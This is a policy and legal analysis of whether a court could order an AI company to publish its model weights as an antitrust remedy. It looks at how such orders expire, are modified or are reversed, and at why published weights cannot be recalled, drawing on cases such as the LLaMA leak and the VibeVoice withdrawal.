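# Publishing AI Model Weights as an Antitrust Remedy: Irreversible Release and Orders That Can Be Reviewed

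## Model weights, access and antitrust remedies: the background

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, forbids firms from using certain unfair means to gain or protect market power. A court that finds a violation can order a remedy, which may require the firm to share the source of its advantage, such as a patent or a body of data. For a company that sells artificial intelligence, the most valuable thing to share may be its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A court could order the company to publish them so that anyone can download and run the model. Antitrust orders normally run for a fixed term, and courts can change them during that term, but anyone who has downloaded the weights keeps their copy after the order changes or ends.

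In a hypothetical case, a court finds that the leading seller of AI models illegally shut out its rivals, and orders it to publish the weights of its main model. Thousands of firms, universities and individuals download the files. Two years later, an appeals court overturns the finding, or the finding stands but researchers discover that the model, once stripped of its safeguards, can significantly help people break into a power company's computers. In either case, the judge can cancel the order, and the company then has no duty to publish updates or its next model. But cancelling the order does not retrieve the downloaded copies. The people who hold them were never parties to the case, many live abroad, and nobody has a list of them. Whether a court can undo more than the order itself depends on what it made the company hand over.

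### Using a model and holding it

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. The developer sets them by training the model on huge numbers of examples, adjusting the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good enough. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than a hundred experts helped to produce. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, which cost almost nothing to copy. Publishing them is therefore attractive as a remedy, because a rival gets the product of the training without paying for it.

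When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question goes to machines that the company controls, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes what changes when people have the weights themselves. They can run the model on their own or rented computers without showing their data to the developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank. They can also alter the model, for instance by training it further on their own material (fine-tuning), which takes far less skill and computing power than building a new one. People can use the same methods to remove safeguards. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or revoke their access.

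Companies can give outsiders different levels of access to a model, from none at all to weights that anyone can download. A closed model stays wholly inside the company. Under hosted access, outsiders use the model through a service, such as a phone app or an interface that takes requests from other companies' software, while the weights remain on the provider's machines. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model this way. Under a revocable licence, the provider gives the weights to a named recipient, who may hold and run them until the permission ends on stated grounds. NTIA gives the related example of vetted researchers who receive weights that the general public does not. Publishing the weights produces an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and the data, and some attach conditions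 to the use of the model, as Meta did with its Llama models. Such conditions can be hard to enforce.

Developers have less control further along this range. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company hosting its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot be sure that anyone will install the fix. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued on similar grounds that open-weight models are harder to keep safe. Anthropic sells hosted access, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Supporters of open weights agree that developers lose control but see this as an advantage, because no single company can then take the model away.

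A provider's power to cut off hosted access also raises a competition concern. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a proposal for a neutrality rule on model providers, warns that a dominant provider has a "kill switch" it can use against customers once they become competitors. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant providers. This makes the choice of remedy awkward. Hosted access is easy to end because the provider keeps the power to cut people off, but a court may have just found the provider abusing that power.

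### What a remedy is for

A remedy in a monopoly case has to end the violation, and it should also reopen the market to competition and deny the firm the gains of its lawbreaking. Miller and Sandrock, in *Defaulting to the Status Quo*, draw these aims from US Supreme Court decisions, though they add that the Court's general statements on the subject conflict somewhat. The gains can include more than money. In the case over Google's search engine, the judge counted the scale that Google had reached through its monopoly as a gain, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes. A court could reason similarly that an AI company's model is arguably a gain from the violation if illegal conduct brought in the users and revenue that paid for it.

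Lawyers divide remedies into behavioural ones, which tell a firm how to act, and structural ones, which change who owns or controls its assets, usually through a forced sale. A court considered both in a second case against Google, over the technology that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema, of a federal court in Virginia, found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets in that business. The Justice Department and a group of states asked for the sale of AdX, the exchange on which Google auctions advertising space. In September 2026 the judge refused and instead ordered changes of conduct, including a duty to let rival exchanges connect to Google's software for website publishers in the same way as AdX does. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she thought a break-up too complex and too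 much work for Google, and expected data sharing and technical compatibility to serve the same purpose.

Such a choice rests on proportionality, the idea that a remedy should be strong enough to cure the violation and no heavier than the cure requires. If two orders would work equally well, the court should prefer the one that does less damage to the firm and to everyone else. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, praised the judge in the search case, with one reservation, for tailoring the remedy "to fit the wrong creating the occasion for the remedy".

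The principle leaves a great deal to judgment. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the European Commission, considering the same advertising conduct, thought only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem. Montoya also favours a break-up, arguing that Google had a record of inventing a new tactic whenever it dropped an old one. If Montoya is right, the lighter remedy was not as effective as a break-up, and proportionality would not have favoured it.

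Publishing model weights fits neither the behavioural nor the structural category well. It resembles a behavioural remedy because the firm has to perform an act and afterwards keeps its business, its staff and its own copy of the model. Its effect is closer to that of structural relief, because the firm permanently loses exclusive control of an asset. Unlike a sale, however, publication does not transfer control to a buyer whom the court can name and approve.

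### Orders and proposals so far

As of early December 2026, no court or competition authority appears to have ordered a company to publish an AI model's weights. Firm proposals to use publication as an antitrust remedy are also hard to find.

The closest request came in the advertising case. Besides the sale of AdX, the plaintiffs wanted Google to publish the code that makes the final choice of advertisement for a space on a web page, so that Google could no longer secretly favour its own exchange. A software expert estimated that the work would take about 24 months. Judge Brinkema's order listed this request among the structural remedies and rejected them all, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the Justice Department left open the possibility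 of an appeal.

Even if the judge had agreed, the ruling would have been a limited precedent for publishing model weights, which are a working product that anyone can run. Auction code shows how one firm's system works, and outsiders would use it mainly to monitor that firm.

Elon Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, demanded that the company return to open source. The complaint's central claim was that OpenAI had broken a promise to put the public before profit.

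Antitrust officials have praised open models without asking courts to compel their release. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reported that Gail Slater, speaking as the Justice Department's antitrust chief, said a truly open model can remove a significant barrier for start-ups. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other US antitrust agency, was warier. *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator* describes firms that use openness to attract developers and then close their models once those developers depend on them. Such a firm would be a natural target for a publication order, but Khan's advice to policymakers was to be vigilant.

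Legal scholars have mostly discussed milder duties than compulsory publication. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) consider three kinds of rule for AI markets: keeping firms out of neighbouring layers of the industry, making them serve competitors on fair terms, and requiring technical compatibility. Their competition reforms do not include compulsory publication. They argue that opening the weights does too little while computing power and training data remain inaccessible. This is a serious objection to the remedy, because a rival with a free model still needs the machines to run it.

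In Europe the debate concerns access. Under EU law, a dominant firm's refusal to supply something competitors cannot do without may be an abuse. Zapata Sevilla (2024), in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, argues that courts should apply the strictest version of that rule to AI models. Under that version, a refusal is an abuse only if the model is indispensable, the refusal can eliminate competition and the firm has no objective justification. Where intellectual property is involved, the refusal must also have kept a new product off the market. His reason is that firms have less incentive to improve their models if they expect to share them on easy terms.

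Compulsory openness might not help the firm's customers. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a mathematical model with an established developer, a business customer that adapts the developer's AI for its own users, and a newcomer that arrives in a second period. Without a duty of openness, the developer may charge a low fee at first so that the customer gains experience with its AI and has a reason to stay. A duty of full openness makes the newcomer's product so easy to adopt that the developer gives up on keeping the customer and raises its fee before the newcomer arrives. The customer then adapts the AI less in the first period, and overall welfare falls if that loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. Under other conditions the duty does no harm or helps, and the harm can disappear when customers can carry their experience over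 to a new supplier. Xu and colleagues use full openness as a limiting case, not a proposal. They also assume the developer knows the rule when it sets its prices, whereas an antitrust order may come after the AI model is already on sale.

### Three senses of "reversible"

Lawyers and engineers can mean different things when they call a step reversible, and for model weights it matters a good deal which of three meanings they intend.

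The legal duty to publish weights is as reversible as any other duty imposed by a court order. If the order lapses, the judge changes it, or a higher court strikes it down, the firm no longer has to do what it required. The company in the invented case could then keep its next model closed. Meta chose to do this in 2026, when, as Xu and colleagues recount, it launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights after making Llama's widely available through 2025. That decision did not affect the Llama files already on other people's machines.

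Ending the recipient's possession is harder, and it depends on knowing who the recipient is. The FTC has indicated that it intends to make companies delete models that they trained on improper data, according to *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024). Such an order applies to a named company, which the agency can inspect and punish. Once weights are published, there is no single company to name. Bengio and colleagues write that published weights "cannot be recalled". A website that hosts the files can remove them, which will stop many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. People also alter the copies. By August 2026 they had published more than 150,000 altered versions of the Qwen models, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone. A court that wanted to recall the original weights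 would also have to decide what to do about the altered versions.

A remedy's effects on the market and on safety can outlast possession of the weights. Suppose a rival holds the weights under licence for two years, then loses the licence and deletes every copy. It keeps the customers it won and whatever its engineers learned, and the firm that wins its appeal does not get these back. Even a customer who had only hosted access, and so never possessed the weights, may have built a business on it. On the safety side, ending access does not undo a break-in already carried out with the model, although only harm beyond what was already possible by other means counts against the release. Assessing any remedy therefore requires finding out what would remain in other people's hands on the day the order ends or a higher court reverses it.

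## How antitrust orders are limited in time, reviewed and changed

While an antitrust order is in force, a court or authority can supervise, tighten, relax or cancel it. These powers affect only future conduct, so they achieve little once the important part of the order has been carried out.

### From entry to expiry

In the United States, an order takes effect through a judgment that a judge signs. The judge usually explains it in a separate opinion, but only the judgment binds the firm. The judgment must describe in reasonable detail what the firm has to do or avoid. Judge Amit Mehta relied on this rule in the Google search case (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). He refused the government's request for a general ban on exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search, browser and AI products, which was meant to cover any gap left by the specific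 bans, because a firm that risks punishment must know precisely what the court has forbidden.

A judgment binds the firm, its staff, its successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts with the firm. It does not automatically bind those who benefit from it. If a court orders a firm to give data to its rivals and wants to control how they use it, the rivals have to accept conditions, usually in a licence. While the order is in force, government lawyers can typically inspect the firm's records and question its staff, and the judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court.

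Most modern American antitrust orders contain a sunset clause. The Justice Department has routinely put one in its judgments since 1979, usually with a term of ten years. FTC orders generally last twenty years, or ten in many merger cases. A firm can ask the FTC to reopen an order before it expires by showing that the law or the facts have changed or that the public interest calls for it.

Older Justice Department judgments often had no end date, so they stayed in force until someone asked a court to end them. By 2018 there were nearly 1,300 of them, some against companies that no longer existed. That April the department began reviewing them and asking courts to end those that no longer protected competition.

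The best known were the Paramount decrees, which had governed the big Hollywood studios since the late 1940s. The studios had to sell their cinemas and give up several ways of licensing films, such as making a cinema take a whole block of films to get the one it wanted. A federal court in New York ended the decrees in August 2020, with a two-year transition for some of the licensing bans. This allowed the studios to license films in blocks again but did not give them back their cinemas, since a forced sale is normally permanent.

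### When a court may change its order

The rules for changing an order before it expires go back to a monopoly suit against the five leading American meat-packers, who settled in 1920 by agreeing, among other things, never to deal in 114 other foods, mainly fish, vegetables, fruit and groceries. A canning company that wanted to sell fruit to one of them got the resulting decree suspended from 1925 to 1929. In 1930 two of the packers, Swift and Armour, asked to be released from much of it, and a lower court agreed to let them sell groceries wholesale.

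The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932). Justice Benjamin Cardozo accepted that a court can always change an order that governs future conduct, even if the firm consented to it and even if its text does not mention such a power. He called such orders "provisional and tentative" and contrasted them with orders that protect settled rights based on nearly permanent facts.

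But Cardozo found that the reasons for the grocery ban still held. The packers owned refrigerated railway cars and branch warehouses, so they could deliver groceries at almost no extra cost and undercut smaller firms until those firms failed. In 1929 Swift and Armour each had sales of more than $1 billion, while the packers' thirteen chief competitors together had sales of $407 million. Lower courts drew a severe test from the case, requiring a firm to show clearly that new and unforeseen conditions had turned the order into a "grievous wrong".

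It was unclear whether the government had to pass the same test when it wanted a stronger order. In 1953 a court found that United Shoe Machinery had monopolised the making of shoe machinery, but refused to split the company into three and imposed restrictions instead. On January 1, 1965, both sides were to report on the decree's effects and could then ask for changes, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1968) recounts.

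The government returned to court and asked for a break-up, arguing that the restrictions had not restored competition. The trial judge refused in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation* (1967), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts. He applied the "grievous wrong" test to the government too, reasoning that the 1953 decree would never have been final if either side could change it on a weaker showing.

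The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Abe Fortas wrote that the decree's specific terms had not used up the court's power to end the monopoly. The *Swift* test restricted defendants who wanted to escape an order before it had achieved its purpose, but it did not stop the government from asking for more when the order had failed. A court could therefore begin an AI remedy with hosted access and order something stronger if the market stayed closed. Publishing the weights first would rule out a later retreat to hosted access, because publication cannot be reversed.

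In *Rufo* (1992), the Supreme Court gave defendants a more flexible test for changing orders they had agreed to. A sheriff had agreed to house prisoners awaiting trial at a Boston jail in single cells, but then had more prisoners than the agreement foresaw. The Court held that "grievous wrong" was not the general standard for changing such agreements. Courts now apply Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets them release a party from a judgment if "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable".

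The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States of America as Amicus Curiae* (2025) describes what a firm must show to have a court order changed. There must be a significant change in the facts or the law that makes compliance much more burdensome, makes the order unworkable because of unforeseen obstacles, or makes it harmful to the public. Inconvenience to the firm is not enough. The new terms must also fit the problem that the change created. In antitrust cases the firm generally also has to show that the order has achieved its purpose, which is hard for a firm that still dominates its market. Firms do sometimes succeed. In 1995 an appeals court in New York agreed to end two decrees against Kodak, the older of them from 1921, after Kodak had lost its power over the market for film.

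An AI company ordered to publish its model weights could use this test if researchers discovered a serious danger in the model. The discovery would be a new fact, and a judge could well find that publication would harm the public. But the rule covers only what the judgment still requires, so winning the motion would excuse the company only from releases it had not yet made.

### A refused request: Steves v. JELD-WEN

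JELD-WEN makes doors and doorskins, the moulded panels that cover the front and back of many interior doors. In 2012 it bought a competitor with a doorskin factory in Towanda, Pennsylvania, which reduced the number of American doorskin makers from three to two. Steves and Sons, a door manufacturer that buys its doorskins, sued JELD-WEN and won. In 2018 Robert Payne, a federal judge in Virginia, ordered JELD-WEN to sell the factory, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2021.

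Finding a buyer took years. Meanwhile, Steves used money that JELD-WEN had paid it in the case to build its own doorskin factory. In May 2024, during the third round of bidding for Towanda, JELD-WEN asked the judge to cancel the sale. It argued that Steves's factory would bring the number of producers back to three and that Steves was no longer at risk of going out of business.

Judge Payne refused JELD-WEN's request in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). He found that counting producers was the wrong approach. Even with its new factory, Steves would need more doorskins than it could make, so it would still have to buy from the two existing suppliers. It would have none to sell to other door manufacturers, who would still have only those two suppliers. JELD-WEN also complained that the price was too low, but the proposed buyer, Woodgrain,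 had offered about 62.5% more than the value JELD-WEN placed on the factory when acquiring it.

Woodgrain completed the purchase in January 2025 for $115 million, according to Woodworking Network's *Woodgrain wins Towanda fight as Jeld-Wen drops challenge ending 10-year battle*. JELD-WEN appealed, and the judges heard arguments in January 2026, but Law360 reported that the company dropped the appeal before they ruled.

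JELD-WEN made its request more than five years after the original order, and the judge could still have granted it in full, because JELD-WEN still owned the factory. A sale has to go through bidding, inspection and contracts, which gives the parties time to go back to court. An AI company that already has the files could publish them within a day, so the judge would have to include any waiting period in the order.

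The case also shows that the power to change an order can deter buyers. One bidder gave the uncertainty from JELD-WEN's request as a reason for withdrawing. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that if firms could easily reopen an order to sell, buyers would stay away, just as they do when an appeal is pending. A start-up deciding whether to build its product on a model it accesses under a court order faces the same uncertainty. Publishing the weights has the advantage of removing that uncertainty, because nobody can take them back.

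Private plaintiffs face a further obstacle. The department read a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. CASA*, to mean that an injunction in a private suit may go no further than the plaintiff needs for complete relief, although other people may benefit incidentally. A rival that sued an AI company on its own behalf might therefore win a licence for itself, but it would struggle to show that its own relief required releasing the weights to everyone. The government has broader powers when it brings the case.

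### An extended order: Microsoft

Courts can also make an order last longer. The decree that settled the US government's case against Microsoft took effect in November 2002 and was to last five years. It required Microsoft, among other things, to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange information with Microsoft's servers, so that other companies' servers could also work with Windows. The licences were of little use without accurate technical documents, which Microsoft produced years late.

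In 2006 Microsoft agreed to extend the licensing duty by two years. In January 2008, at the request of a group of states, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other provisions to November 2009 as well. The decree allowed her to add up to two years if Microsoft had wilfully and systematically violated it. She relied instead on her general power to modify the decree, and treated the long delay as an unforeseen change that had kept the decree from working as planned. The parties later agreed to another eighteen months, and the decree expired in May 2011, after eight and a half years.

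The extension was worthwhile because Microsoft still owed its rivals finished documents, corrections and continued licences, which they needed and only Microsoft could supply. Extending an order to publish weights would likewise be useful only for fixes and newer models.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, the European Commission can itself find an infringement and order a remedy, and the EU's courts can review its decision. Under Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003, the main law on enforcing the competition rules, the Commission can order a firm to end an infringement and can impose behavioural or structural remedies that are proportionate and necessary. The article sets no standard term for these remedies.

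In cases that end in an agreement under Article 9, the firm offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding, often for a fixed number of years. The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the firm breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can also impose fines. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show millions of Windows users the choice of web browsers it had promised in 2009.

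The Digital Markets Act, a newer EU law, places standing duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The Commission can issue a decision specifying what a gatekeeper must do to comply. Article 8(9) allows it to reopen that decision if the facts have changed materially, if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the measures prove ineffective. The last ground resembles the *United Shoe* rule, because the Commission can strengthen a failed measure without proving that the firm disobeyed it.

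In Britain, a 2024 law lets the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, normally for five years, and then set requirements for the firm's conduct. The CMA must keep these requirements under review and can vary or revoke them. It can also change remedies from its older market investigations if circumstances have changed.

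These European and British powers are in some ways wider than an American court's, because the authority can act without waiting for a party to file a motion. But they too are powers over the regulated firm and do not extend to everyone who has received something from it.

### The Google search judgment

The Google search case is the closest modern comparison, because the court ordered a dominant firm to share valuable digital material with rivals, including AI companies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) is dated December 5, 2025, and most of it was to take effect sixty days later. It lasts six years, but the court can extend it, and the federal government, the states and Google can end it early if they agree that it is no longer necessary. Google has appealed and asked for a stay of the duty to share data.

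Under the judgment, Google must provide three main kinds of material:

| What Google provides | How it provides it | What the recipient has when the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Data about its search index: the addresses of the web pages it covers, when it first and last visited them, and how likely each is to be spam | A one-time snapshot, within 30 days after a rival qualifies | A copy that gradually goes out of date |
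| Data from users' searches that went into two of Google's internal models | At least two deliveries, after privacy safeguards are in place | Copies, plus any improvements made with them |
| Live search results and search advertisements | An online connection, under five-year licences | No further supply from Google |

Google does not have to share its trained models. The judgment excludes intellectual property and trade secrets, such as "post-trained LLMs", from the user data Google must hand over. Post-trained LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots, that the developer has refined for use. Rivals get the data that went into certain models but have to build their own.

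The exclusion clarifies one duty in a case about search, and does not rule out a court ordering a company to release a model in another case. But it fits Judge Mehta's reasoning about the whole remedy. Google's illegal contracts had brought it far more searches than its rivals received, and the data from those searches improved its results. Mehta intended data sharing to narrow that gap while leaving rivals to develop products that differ from Google's. A rival that received a finished model would have less reason to develop a different product.

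Only a "qualified competitor" can receive anything. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to US national security. It must prove every year that it still meets these conditions.

The government called the yearly check "unnecessary red tape" and preferred to audit companies that had aroused suspicion. Google replied that a company could qualify, collect the data and then abandon its plans to compete. The judge sided with Google, writing that by the time anyone has a reason to start an audit, the harm has probably happened. He expected established companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to pass the yearly check easily.

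A recipient may use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product that answers questions. It may not share or sell the data without permission from the court or the Technical Committee, a group of five experts who help the government supervise the judgment. Judge Mehta worried that the data could reveal sensitive things about individuals even after privacy protections. But he allowed recipients to ask for exceptions, because a joint venture might have a good reason to share the data and nobody yet knew how the remedy would work.

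Live search results come with tighter limits. A recipient may not pass them on to other search companies, and Judge Mehta agreed with Google that recipients should not use them to train language models. Recipients are supposed to rely on these results while they develop their own search engines, and the share of searches they may send to Google shrinks over time. The licences last five years even if the judgment expires first. The judge reasoned that otherwise Google could drag out negotiations until little time was left, and a company that qualified in the fifth year would get almost no benefit. A company that signs near the end of the judgment could therefore receive results until about 2037.

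The Technical Committee can interview Google's staff, inspect its systems and study its source code. The committee reports to the government every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. Google pays for the committee's work.

The judgment also limits Google's power to cut off its rivals, which matters for any remedy based on hosted access. If Google believes that a recipient of search results has broken the terms, it can act under the contract but must inform the Technical Committee at the same time. For advertisements, it must give notice before acting. If the government objects and goes to court, Google must wait at least two weeks, and longer if the judge intervenes.

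Judge Mehta could leave several questions open because he kept the power to return to them. Google had proposed that recipients use the data only to serve people in the United States. Mehta dropped this limit because it might be impractical, but said he would reconsider if necessary. He also promised to revisit the permitted uses if Google exploited the wording to make the remedy useless. In his earlier opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), he declined to include in the judgment a conditional sale of Android, Google's phone operating system. He later cited *United Shoe* for the court's power to order additional relief, even after the judgment period has passed, but did not decide in advance what the government would have to prove to get it.

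For four years after the judgment expires, the government and the states can still go back to court with evidence that Google violated it while it was in force. They can ask for penalties and for at least four more years of compliance.

The judgment does not require recipients to return or delete data when the judgment expires or when they stop qualifying. The licence could add that duty, since the judgment sets only some of the licence's terms. But the judge made clear that recipients may use the data to improve their algorithms and products, and deleting the data would not undo improvements already made to a search engine.

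### What each tool must still be able to control

Expiry ends the firm's duty, but it changes a rival's position only if the rival depends on something the firm keeps supplying. Google can stop answering a rival's queries when a licence for live search results runs out, but the rival keeps its snapshot of the index data after the duty to share that data ends.

Changing an order has an effect only if the firm still has something to do under it, or if the recipients are still under conditions that the court can change. If the first delivery of user data turned out to expose people's identities, Judge Mehta could require stronger privacy protection before the second. He could also try to stop recipients from using the first delivery, but he could not make it private again.

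A reversal on appeal removes the legal basis for the order, but a court can restore the firm's earlier position only if it knows who received the asset and can make them return it or pay for it. The Towanda factory is in one place and has one owner, so a court could at least try to undo the sale. The recipients of Google's data are companies that applied by name, so a court could identify them.

Misuse can be punished only if someone detects it, identifies who did it and has a way to penalize them. Under the Google judgment, audits can reveal misuse, and a company that breaks the rules can lose its right to future data. That threat is weaker against a company that already has all the data it wants.

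If a court ordered an AI company to publish the weights of its current model and of each new model for six years, the four tools could still prevent the publication of later models. When the term ended, the company could keep the weights of its next model private. If a danger appeared in the second year, the judge could cancel the publication planned for the third. A reversal on appeal would cancel all the publications still to come. This control matters because AI improves quickly, and a model from the third year may be far more capable than one from the first.

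None of these steps would affect the weights already published. Expiry would not matter to the holders, because they need nothing more from the company, and neither a modification nor a reversal would bind them, because they are not parties to the case. A recipient of Google's data risks losing its supply if it misuses the data, but a holder of the weights would not, even if the company could identify and sue it. In Cardozo's terms, the order would still be provisional, but its effect would be very nearly permanent.

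## What can still be undone after weights are published

Cancelling an order does not retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. A developer, a website or a court may still be able to act against some copies, depending on where they are and who holds them. A website can delete a public copy in seconds, but nobody can act against a copy on a private computer without knowing it is there.

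### How the copies spread

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading the files to a site such as Hugging Face. Until someone downloads them, publication is fully reversible. The developer can delete the page, the site can block it, and a court can order either to do so. If many people are waiting for the model, this period is very short. After the first download, the developer loses the controls it has under hosted access, including the power to shut the whole system down (Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

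Alibaba's Qwen models are the most copied today. In August 2026, Alibaba said they had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in the previous six months (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for the year so far, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (Darth Sahara, *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, 2026). These figures do not show how many people have copies, because one company's servers may download the same files thousands of times, and copies passed on by portable drive are not counted. Alibaba's larger total may also include downloads from other sites, such as its own ModelScope, which an American court would find harder to reach.

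Some people who download a model upload it again as a public copy, called a mirror, often for mundane reasons. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, for example, mirrors several Microsoft speech models so that the studio's software can download them all from one place. A site can find exact mirrors fairly easily by computing a short fingerprint from each file and comparing it with the original's. A developer with legal grounds can then ask the site to remove them, and a court with authority over the site can order their removal.

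The fingerprints no longer match once somebody alters the files, so a site that searches only for exact copies would miss altered ones. A common alteration is compression, also called quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes using two compressed versions of a Qwen model with 125 billion weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, the model would fill about 250 gigabytes. The compressed files took up 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes, small enough for a desktop computer with a large memory.

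Other people fine-tune the model and publish the result. In the first seven months of 2026, they and people who compress models added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen-based versions to Hugging Face a day, according to the site's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) reported a total above 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, probably because it counts more broadly.

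Hugging Face can trace many modified versions of a published model because uploaders usually name the original on the page, though nothing forces them to be truthful. Some versions contain only the changes and cannot run without the original, so deleting the original makes them harder for newcomers to use, while others are complete models. A court that wanted to recall modified versions would have to decide how much of the original a version must contain for the order to cover it. Distillation makes that question harder, because a model trained on the original's outputs need not contain any of the original's weights.

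Many copies end up on private machines, where only the holder can see what the model is asked and how it answers. If the holder has removed the model's safeguards, the developer cannot restore them. A court could order a known person to delete the files and punish a refusal, but it would be difficult to check that the person had deleted every copy, because a whole model may fit on a memory stick. For example, the larger of Microsoft's VibeVoice speech-generation models takes up 17.6 gigabytes.

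### Attempts to withdraw a model

Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders pass pieces directly to one another. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code, and some pages disappeared. But a torrent needs no central site, so the files kept circulating, and within weeks programmers were running versions of the model on laptops. In July Meta itself published the next generation, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses.

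Meta could not get its weights back, even though it had chosen the recipients individually and the people who passed the files around had no permission to do so. A company under a publication order would be in a weaker position.

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published a family of language models called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later. The team said it had forgotten a toxicity test, a check for abusive or harmful output that Microsoft required before release. Users had already downloaded the weights and soon put them back on Hugging Face, which the licence allowed. Microsoft could still run the test, but it could no longer keep the model from the public until the model passed.

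Microsoft withdrew another release in 2025. On August 25 it published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers and can imitate a person's voice from a recording. On September 5 Microsoft announced on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose and that it had removed the code. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft also removed the weights of the larger version, but Microsoft's page still links to those of the smaller one.

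A user had uploaded the larger version's weights to Hugging Face on September 4, the day before the notice, and other people preserved the code. AEmotion Studio's mirror brings the weights and code back together. The studio's software can also compress the model while running it, so it needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. By June 2026, someone had published another version for Apple computers, *VibeVoice CoreAI*.

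Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the material, and AEmotion Studio maintains that this permission still holds. The mirror keeps two of Microsoft's safeguards, a spoken notice that the speech is computer-generated and an inaudible watermark. Microsoft had also logged requests to look for abuse, but it can do that only when the requests reach a machine it can observe.

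Microsoft kept control of what it had not yet published. In December 2025 it released a smaller model for live speech that offers a fixed set of voices. According to AEmotion Studio, users cannot add new ones because Microsoft has not published the component that would let them.

These cases may make withdrawal look harder than it usually is, but popular models are the right comparison for an antitrust remedy, because a court would have no reason to order publication of a model that nobody wanted. People mirror the models they want, and the deletion of an unpopular one attracts no attention. Of all the models on Hugging Face, 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the site's August report. Many of those could probably disappear for good.

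### Recall and deletion orders

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the July 27, 2026 version on the Commission's *Article 93* page. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as the most extreme measures available and the power to "request" them as a power to require them. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

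The European Commission's power to recall AI models took effect on August 2, 2026, but the Commission prefers to begin with technical talks, according to its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a recall.

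If the model is available only through hosted access, the provider can comply by switching it off for European users. If the weights have been published, a withdrawal could still stop the provider from supplying the files to anyone new. A recall would be much less effective. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return, or to take it out of service or disable it. The definition applies to systems that "deployers" use, a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act does not separately define the recall of a model, so it is uncertain whether the same limits apply.

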